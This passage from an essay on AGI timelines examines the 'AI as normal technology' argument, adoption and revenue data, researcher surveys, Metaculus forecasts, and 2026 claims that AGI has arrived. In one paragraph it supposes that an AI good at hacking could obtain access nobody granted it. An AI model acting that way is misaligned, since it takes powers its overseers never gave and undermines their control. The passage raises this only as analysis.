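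AI may also be a different kind of technology from electricity. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a tool for invention, as the microscope was. It could therefore help produce the further inventions needed for its own adoption. But they warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies.

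Another difference is that factories had to buy motors and wiring, whereas an AI company can offer a new model to anyone with an internet connection on the day it is ready. This weakens the comparison less than it might seem, because factories needed most of the 40 years to reorganise.

### Why no threshold would mark a break

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which they consider a real milestone. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb worked, and its use changed world politics almost immediately. They expect people to disagree about whether a system is AGI, and they expect its arrival to change little at first.

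People would disagree about whether AGI had arrived because each of the usual definitions has problems. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, whether a system qualifies depends on the world as well as on the system. For example, an AI with good ideas still cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on patients. No laboratory test could settle whether a system meets this definition, and firms would find out only after years of using the system. A definition based on test scores is easier to check but encourages developers to train for the tests. A definition based on humanlike understanding requires some way to observe that understanding inside the system, and AI would probably transform the economy long before it resembled people in every respect.

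They expect little immediate change because, if a company announced AGI tomorrow, the last three of the four stages would still lie ahead: product design, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan adds that existing models could transform the economy if firms and governments spent a couple of decades adapting to them. In that sense, he agrees with people who say that AGI is already here.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the race between the United States and China. A few months' lead in building models matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive. They think America's real advantage is in putting AI to use, because American firms are more digitised, use more cloud computing and train their workers better.

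Danger is a harder case for "AI as Normal Technology", because a harmful ability can do damage without wide adoption. The paper separates capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings allow it to do. People decide whether an AI may order materials or direct experiments, so the paper argues that they can stay in control however capable AI becomes. The distinction is useful, but capability can increase power, since a system that is good enough at hacking may obtain access that nobody gave it. A new capability for cyberattacks could therefore matter within days, even if an equally large advance in office work took decades to have its full effect.

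### Objections to the concept of AGI

Other critics think talk of AGI does harm whether or not the technology is close. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, if AGI will soon solve climate change, the emissions of data centres seem justified, and nobody has to explain how the solution would work. The institute attributes this reasoning to Eric Schmidt, Google's former head. It argues that the promise of AGI also gives governments an excuse to ignore the effects of existing AI and keeps investment flowing into ever larger computing projects, which favours the few companies that already control most of the computing power. It cites as a warning the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, an American government programme that spent a billion dollars on seeking broad advances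 in AI and missed its targets.

This account explains why companies would talk about AGI even if it were far away, but it does not show that AGI is far away, since a claim can be both profitable and true. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model and ask for compulsory waiting periods also fits the account poorly, because both slow the company down. But the institute thinks warnings of catastrophe also help the industry, by making its products seem all-powerful.

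Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and that the preoccupation with AGI encourages bad science. For example, a team trying to make progress towards AGI can count almost any higher score as success, whereas a team trying to detect one type of cancer on scans can find out that it has failed. They want researchers to set specific goals, pursue several worthwhile ones at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

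A vague concept can still be useful. Biologists study life without an agreed definition of it, and some AI researchers kept working on broad systems because they were aiming for general ability, even when most of the field had turned to separate problems. Sarma and colleagues at RAND make a similar case for planning, suggesting that forecasters ask how a particular investment or treaty would change how AI develops, and that governments match each policy to the relevant evidence. A government that followed this advice would plan around specific abilities and effects, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want from researchers.

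### What the figures for 2026 measure

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI's abilities should grow much faster than its effects. News about models cannot test this, and data on use, profits and jobs are more relevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers not to find the normal-technology view more convincing because GPT-5 had disappointed people, or less convincing if someone announced a breakthrough the next day.

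In 2026, about 1.2 billion people, roughly one in seven, used ChatGPT at least once a week. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access to a tool from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people make too much of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because it apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. But the count has since grown about sixfold, which curiosity alone is unlikely to explain.

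Firms have adopted AI more slowly. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms that report using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. If adoption follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, the share would reach 80% in about seven more years at this pace. Firms usually start using AI well before they reorganise around it. The figure also counts all firms equally, whatever their size, so if large firms adopt sooner, the share of workers whose employers use AI is higher.

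In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may be failing to turn AI into useful work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they may also be paying the costs of adoption before they see the benefits. Competition can also keep real gains from showing up in profits by forcing firms to pass savings on to customers. The 37% figure counts only whether respondents reported an effect, so it would not change if the effect doubled at firms that already had one.

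Programming is the clearest example of a gap between activity and results. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents increased the number of lines they wrote eightfold, but the number of software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan summarizes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that appears to be the same study. The summary reports an increase of up to 180% in coding activity, presumably on a different measure, and no matching rise in downloads.

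Their explanation is that programmers also have to decide what to build and to deliver something they can answer for, and AI has done little to shorten either task. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI makes a share f of a job k times faster, total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

With f at one third and k at 8, output rises by 41%. Even instant coding could not raise it by more than 50%. The 30% rise in releases is reasonably close to the calculated 41%. However, lines of code are a poor measure of speed, and programmers may have made each release larger or written private tools that were never released. The limit also depends on people continuing to do the rest of the work. If AI could do half of that too, f would be two thirds and output could triple.

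Revenue is better evidence of rapid change. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and the unconfirmed Axios report of September 2026 put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The two total about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be less than they gain, or more if firms are still experimenting or start-ups are spending their investors' money.

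The two companies' combined revenue is still small enough to fit the normal-technology view, but its growth rate is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. If it tripled in each of the next three years, it would reach about $3.6 trillion, or 3% of present world output. Customers would be unlikely to keep paying that much for a technology they had not learned to use.

AI has had little visible effect on layoffs so far. Since March 2025, New York State has asked firms whether automation contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Firms may under-report AI's role to the state, but in one survey 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise it when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble.

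Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment, because a firm that needs fewer people can hire fewer instead. They cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that, since ChatGPT's release, software employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement.

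A hiring slowdown caused by AI would affect new entrants first, which fits the Stanford result. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom would also affect them first, and both hit technology firms hard. The gap would also grow if young people chose less exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the change could still be gradual for the economy as a whole, though it would be sudden for someone trying to start a career in programming.

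### Whether AI could remove its own barriers

The comparison with electricity fails if AI can adapt firms to its own use. A motor could not redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI might study how a firm works, redesign its procedures and prepare the evidence a regulator requires. If it learned on the job as people do, the firm might not need to reorganise at all, since firms already know how to take on new employees. Where established firms refused to change, new firms built around AI could take their customers.

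The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* points out that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, notes that Narayanan himself seems to foresee chief executives being able to hand most of their big decisions to AI, and asks how such a technology could be called normal.

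Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many barriers to AI's impact lie outside the AI system, so a better system cannot remove them. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, whether a person or an AI designed the drug. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because institutions are hard to reform. Competition can also cancel out the gains. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit produce more documents, neither side benefits and the court has more to read.

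This answer is convincing for trials, laws and institutions, but weaker for other barriers that Narayanan lists, such as poor reliability and the unwritten knowledge of doctors and lawyers. Developers can improve reliability in the laboratory, and a model capable of continual learning could pick up unwritten knowledge at work. In an industry with few legal restrictions, these improvements might remove most of the delay. Software is such an industry, and its unusually fast adoption of coding agents suggests that capability matters more there than the comparison with factories implies.

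Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people will give up the decisions that remain. They expect programmers to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy work. As AI takes over some choices, they stop giving a firm an advantage over its rivals, and people move on to harder ones. This has happened repeatedly in programming, but it will continue only if people remain better than AI at the harder choices.

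Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that AI research that speeds itself up is the development most likely to prove them wrong. In 2026 Narayanan claimed only that their framework holds unless something like this happens. Even if it does, he doesn't expect sudden mass unemployment. He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which guarantees the others. An AI that improved itself might become faster and cheaper without becoming more creative, because a program can measure speed and cost, but nobody knows how to measure creativity well.

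Narayanan's team has begun to test this. It gives AI agents a budget of a few thousand dollars and a question from a finished but unpublished paper, so that the agents cannot look up the answer and the paper's researchers can judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in two such projects, but that the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few for a general conclusion, and companies have since released stronger models.

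Part of the theory is hard to test because Narayanan and Kapoor offer it as a prescription as well as a prediction. They want laws and norms that keep people accountable for what AI does, which would also slow its effects. If companies quickly handed control to AI instead, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that society had made a bad choice and that their account of the barriers was still right. However, they have made one near-term prediction in response to *AI 2027*, which is that the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025.

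## What surveys and forecasting platforms expect

Most of the forecasts described so far come from people defending a particular argument about AI. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect dates from hundreds or thousands of people with differing views. Most of these dates have moved much earlier since 2020, but they still range from 2028 to the end of the century, depending on who is asked and how human-level AI is defined.

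### Four surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. In its best-known question, it asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, using the stricter definition that covers every task. It asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI (every task) | Years ahead | Even chance for every occupation |
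|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though GPT-3 came out in between. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the 2022 forecast as 2059, and a later analysis put it at 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported that the forecast then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in little more than a year. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys probably explains much of the change.

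AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The answers were 21 months old by then and predated the wide use of reasoning models and coding agents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the dates and the method.

Analysts calculate these dates from the whole group's answers, and none is a typical respondent's own. Each person supplies three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts fit a curve through each person's points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. If five people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 70%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the average is 50%, so the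 group's date is 2047, although three of the five think HLMI will probably come later.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. Some respondents name the year in which the chance reaches a given level, and others give the chance for a given year. Sarma and colleagues at RAND report that framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is as large as the whole drop from 2022 to 2023. But according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions in those two years were nearly identical, so framing probably didn't cause the drop.

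### Every task and every occupation

The 69-year gap between the two 2023 answers is hard to explain. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's or plumber's job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the 2016 respondents also gave a longer time for jobs (120 years) than for tasks (45 years), although the wording made the two questions logically equivalent.

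The AI Impacts questionnaire (2022) defines full automation as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply, and it tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. By that definition, the later date for full automation does not include time for firms to adopt the machines, though Sarma and colleagues describe it as including economic deployment. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, but a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* argues that costs and laws should delay full automation only slightly.

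The order of the questions may have had more effect. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered several specific jobs and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" without picturing a particular job. AI Impacts asked different people the two questions, so the inconsistency is between groups and not necessarily within any one person's answers.

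News reports usually quote only the earlier date. Grace acknowledged in 2022 that leaving the occupation answers out of the headline figure biased it. The 2023 respondents gave full automation of occupations a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so their estimate for 2047 must be between 10% and 50%. Averaging that with the 50% from the question about human-level machines gives a 30% to 50% chance of such machines by 2047.

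### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put a different question to its standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

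The 2050 date is easy to misquote, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Combining the two answers gives roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

as the chance of AGI by 2050. An even chance overall requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which comes some years after 2050. These are approximations, since medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly.

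Letting the panel decide whether AGI exists avoids the need for an agreed test, but it means that members are predicting one another's opinions. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* raised a related problem with an earlier question, in which members predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030. A member who expects 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress does not necessarily think rapid progress has a 30% chance. The institute agreed to correct another error the commenter found in its report of those results.

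The panel's dates may also be too late. FRI says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Participants in its 2022 forecasting tournament also underestimated progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure in his bet with Yudkowsky. These errors are a reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, though they don't show by how much. Someone who underestimates test scores may still be right about how long AI will take to get from high scores to outperforming strong professionals in every office job.

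### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus and revise it at any time. Its questions need criteria that a stranger could apply, so its two main AGI questions each list four tests that a single system must pass.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
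| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on the MMLU exam, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming test on the first attempt |
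| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from written instructions |
| Median date on 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Forecasters | About 1,800 | About 1,900 |

In 2020, the forecast date for the first general AI system was around 2070. It has since moved about 38 years earlier, to around 2032. Neither list of criteria requires a system to hold a job, do research or keep learning. A system that could not replace one office worker might pass the first list. The AI desk worker imagined for 2030 would fail the second because it has no hands.

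The forecast date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, while models improved on nearly every measure. The criteria could explain this. Developers train language models on much of the web, where old SAT papers are common, so a very capable model can break the rule limiting them in training data. Someone also has to run all four tests on one system and publish the results. Forecasters who expect such delays will predict a later date without thinking any less of the technology.

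### Who answers

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at such venues. People who object to the questions may also choose not to reply. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had replied at similar rates, but that comparison cannot detect differences in opinion between people who reply and people who don't.

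Other surveys show how much forecasts can depend on who is asked. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 about the older, easier version of HLMI. The median answer was 2040 among people from AGI conferences and 2050 among a group of highly cited AI researchers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median of 2033 for AGI.

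The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 52.4% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% held both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may have answered one of the questions carelessly. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by eight points or more by chance alone.

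### The record of past forecasts

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. A common explanation is that such a date is near enough to attract interest but too distant to embarrass the forecaster.

A predicted date that keeps receding can also come from a consistent belief. Suppose someone thinks AGI depends on a discovery with a 3.4% chance of happening each year. The chance that it has not happened after 20 years is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so the person's median is 20 years away. If ten years pass without the discovery and the person still thinks the yearly chance is 3.4%, the median is again 20 years away.

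AI Impacts' respondents have not followed this pattern. The time they expected until HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, whereas a habit of naming a comfortable distance would have kept it constant. But their last two answers, 24 and 18 years, fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's range, as do both FRI medians, 24 and 21. The old habit may still influence people's forecasts when they have little else to go on.

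No forecast of when AGI will arrive has yet been clearly tested, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If 2027 passes without it, that will only slightly favour a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance, by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Forecasts of smaller milestones are more informative. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but it did so about three years earlier. Grace and colleagues caution that expertise in AI does not make someone an expert forecaster.

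### Agreement without independence

Sarma and colleagues argue that dates have moved earlier in surveys, on prediction platforms and in compute-based models, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. The methods are not very independent, however. Metaculus users read the compute models, the modellers follow the forecasting platforms, and everyone saw ChatGPT. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth only

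n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, 1,580 respondents are worth about five. A larger sample measures researchers' opinions more precisely but hardly reduces an error they all share.

A study of language models is an extreme example, though it concerns risk, not dates. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For human researchers, the same range was 0% to 70%. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls, so their agreement adds little to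 those polls.

### Whether the shift is evidence

Extrapolating the shift in forecast dates as if it were a trend in technology would be a mistake. The HLMI date moved 18 years earlier in the roughly two and a half years before December 2024. If it kept moving at that pace, the forecast date would be the current date around the start of 2027, and machines would by then have to do every task better than people, including physical work such as laying bricks.

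A forecaster who can predict how her forecast will change should change it now. If she gives 2042 today and is sure that she will give 2037 next year, she already has reason to say 2037. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters react too slowly to new results, which fits FRI's finding about benchmarks. But not all revisions have been toward earlier dates. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved later, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 before bringing them forward in 2026.

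How much the shift should influence a reader depends on what the reader already knows. For someone who doesn't follow AI, it is good evidence that results have surprised people who do. Someone who has already adjusted their expected date for METR's time horizons and the Epoch index would count the same facts twice if they adjusted it again to follow the survey respondents. Such a reader learns something new only when forecasters have non-public information, and AI Impacts' surveys probably under-represent the people most likely to have it, researchers inside the leading companies.

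## Claims that AGI has arrived

Since 2023, some researchers and company heads have said that AGI is already here. If they are right, the pre-AGI period is over, and people who still predict AGI's arrival in surveys and on forecasting sites have a more demanding threshold in mind. The early claims were based on how many subjects one language model could handle. The claims made in September 2026 were about a single product, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the mathematical proofs that AI systems helped produce that autumn gave supporters new evidence.

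### Two claims from 2023

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research tried an early version of GPT-4 before its release and described it in their March 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Scientific American cites their declaration as an example of how hard such announcements are to interpret without an agreed definition of AGI.

Bubeck's team worried that GPT-4's training data included the standard tests, so they invented tasks unlikely to appear on the web. They asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many primes, and for a unicorn drawn in a computer language meant for technical diagrams. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4's answer was to lay the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and rest the laptop on them.

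A model is less likely to have memorised the answers to invented tasks, but readers see only the examples that the researchers chose. If a model succeeds at 30% of such tasks, a team that tries 200 will have about 60 successes to print, and its paper could look much the same as one about a model that succeeds at 90%. Bubeck and colleagues did print failures, including mistakes in arithmetic and in tasks that require planning a text in advance, and they admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the work exactly, because the public received a different version of the model.

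"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) described GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete version of AGI. The paper's definition of intelligence, which 52 psychologists had endorsed in 1994, includes learning from experience, which GPT-4 did not do after its training ended.

That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University dropped the qualification in an essay titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They compared the leading models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. Their main evidence was that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

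In his interview with Musser, Agüera y Arcas explains this by calling language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He accepts that a person with brain damage can lose the use of words and still play chess or compose music, but he sees no such separation between language and reasoning in the models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

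Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He may well be right about their breadth, but they had little immediate effect on the economy, so knowing that AI has passed his threshold doesn't help predict what happens next.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They answered yes. Their reasoning, which Johnson summarises for the university, comes down to six premises:

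1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists of breadth, or ability in many fields, and depth, or strong performance within them.
3. No individual human knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal mastery.
4. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and fairness requires the same standard for machines.
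5. Language models behave in the ways that lead us to credit people with it.
6. The things that models lack, such as a body or goals of their own, are not part of general intelligence.

For the fifth premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 experiment in San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. They think current models have reached the first two tiers. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because very few people achieve it.

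They defend the sixth premise with examples. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. The Oracle of Delphi would have counted as intelligent if its answers had been accurate, even though it spoke only when asked a question.

The third premise is true, but it shows only that a machine needn't do what no single person can do, not that it can lack an ability nearly every person has. A surgeon who cannot fly an aircraft could learn to, and she would remember tomorrow what her instructor told her today. GPT-5 scored zero for this kind of memory on the scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues. Chen and colleagues answer a related objection, that models need far more examples than children do, by pointing out that someone who became a chess master in ten years plays as well as someone who did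 so in one. That is a good defence of a slow learner, but it doesn't cover a system whose learning mostly stops when its training ends.

### Replies to the *Nature* comment

Within days, philosophers raised several objections in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition seems to shift. The comment starts from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Later it dismisses the demand for a body as "an anthropocentric bias", although the definition itself takes humans as the standard. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system could have breadth and depth in the sense of the second premise and still fall well short of AGI as defined in OpenAI's charter, which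 requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Tim Maudlin attacked the fourth premise with an old thought experiment about a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up its replies in the table would behave perfectly without being intelligent. Such a table could not exist, because there are 30^1000 (about 10^1477) possible conversations of 1,000 characters in a 30-symbol alphabet, and only around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but says his point is conceptual. He argues that when a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answer, and we are entitled to use that knowledge. Similarly, a glance is enough to tell that the apples in a grocery grew on a tree, unless we know that someone has been making convincing imitations.

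He is right that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence. But the size of the lookup table counts against the comparison. A language model is far too small to store a reply for every conversation it can handle, so it must work out its replies by some more general procedure. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

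Other critics share his suspicion of behavioural evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to the comment's reliance on functionalism, a theory that identifies a mind by what it does rather than what it is made of. Marcus argues that Chen and colleagues mistake ever better statistical approximation for intelligence, and that their argument succeeds only by changing what AGI has historically meant. Will Conner wrote on Daily Nous that general intelligence might require the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the comment dismisses this idea in a few sentences. Martin Peterson, however, found the article convincing.

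One commenter objected that a language model's errors are unpredictable compared with a person's. He thought a professor who answers questions outside her field can usually say where she might be wrong, and that her errors tend to fall in those places. Researchers could test this by asking people and models how confident they are in each answer and comparing the results.

Most forecasts of AGI do not depend on whether intelligence requires particular inner workings. OpenAI's charter and the survey definition of HLMI refer only to what a machine can do, so Maudlin's perfect look-up table would satisfy both if anyone could build it.

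### The "AGI era"

Company heads have claimed AGI with less supporting argument. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said AGI had already been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, noted that recent research papers disagreed. According to R&D World, Huang was using a modest standard, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said around the same time that he was "basically 70 to 80% there".

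OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model." Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when reporters pressed him, and notes that OpenAI's launch page did not describe Astra as AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

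Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had just called the Texas data centre built by his company, Crusoe, "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). Huang's company had sold OpenAI the more than 100,000 chips used to train the model. Within hours, Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted by Forrester). Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors were unmoved too.

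The AGI Society, which grew out of the research community that first used the term "AGI", published its evaluation on 10 September. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it assessed Astra against tests that others had proposed. Its table begins with Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. For both, the table lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning that the support comes from earlier models and nobody had given Astra either test.

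The Lovelace Test may also have become too easy. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how language models acquired their abilities. Under a literal reading of the test, a model could therefore count as original because its designers don't understand it.

Evidence on some of the other proposals covers only part of what each one requires:

| Proposed test | Requirement | Evidence on Astra |
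|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Met with OpenAI's memory features, but ARC Prize does not accept this as proof of AGI |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Do at least eight of ten | Marcus estimated one or two |
| DeepMind's levels | Match skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | No agreed benchmark exists |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of professional tasks |

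The Marcus estimate appears in Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). The two scores in the last row are OpenAI's own and are hard to interpret without results for people on the same tasks. A system that completes 41% of a set of jobs could perform much worse than the professionals who do them, or better if the jobs are hard enough. The coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. Astra has sliced cucumbers with a robot arm, which is far less than this test requires.

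Several researchers doubted that any test could support the claim. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He thinks the word "general" probably rules out a single test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the charter's definition because the economic value of a task depends on wages, laws and institutions. She also objected to OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", because it does not specify which humans or at what. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

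### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

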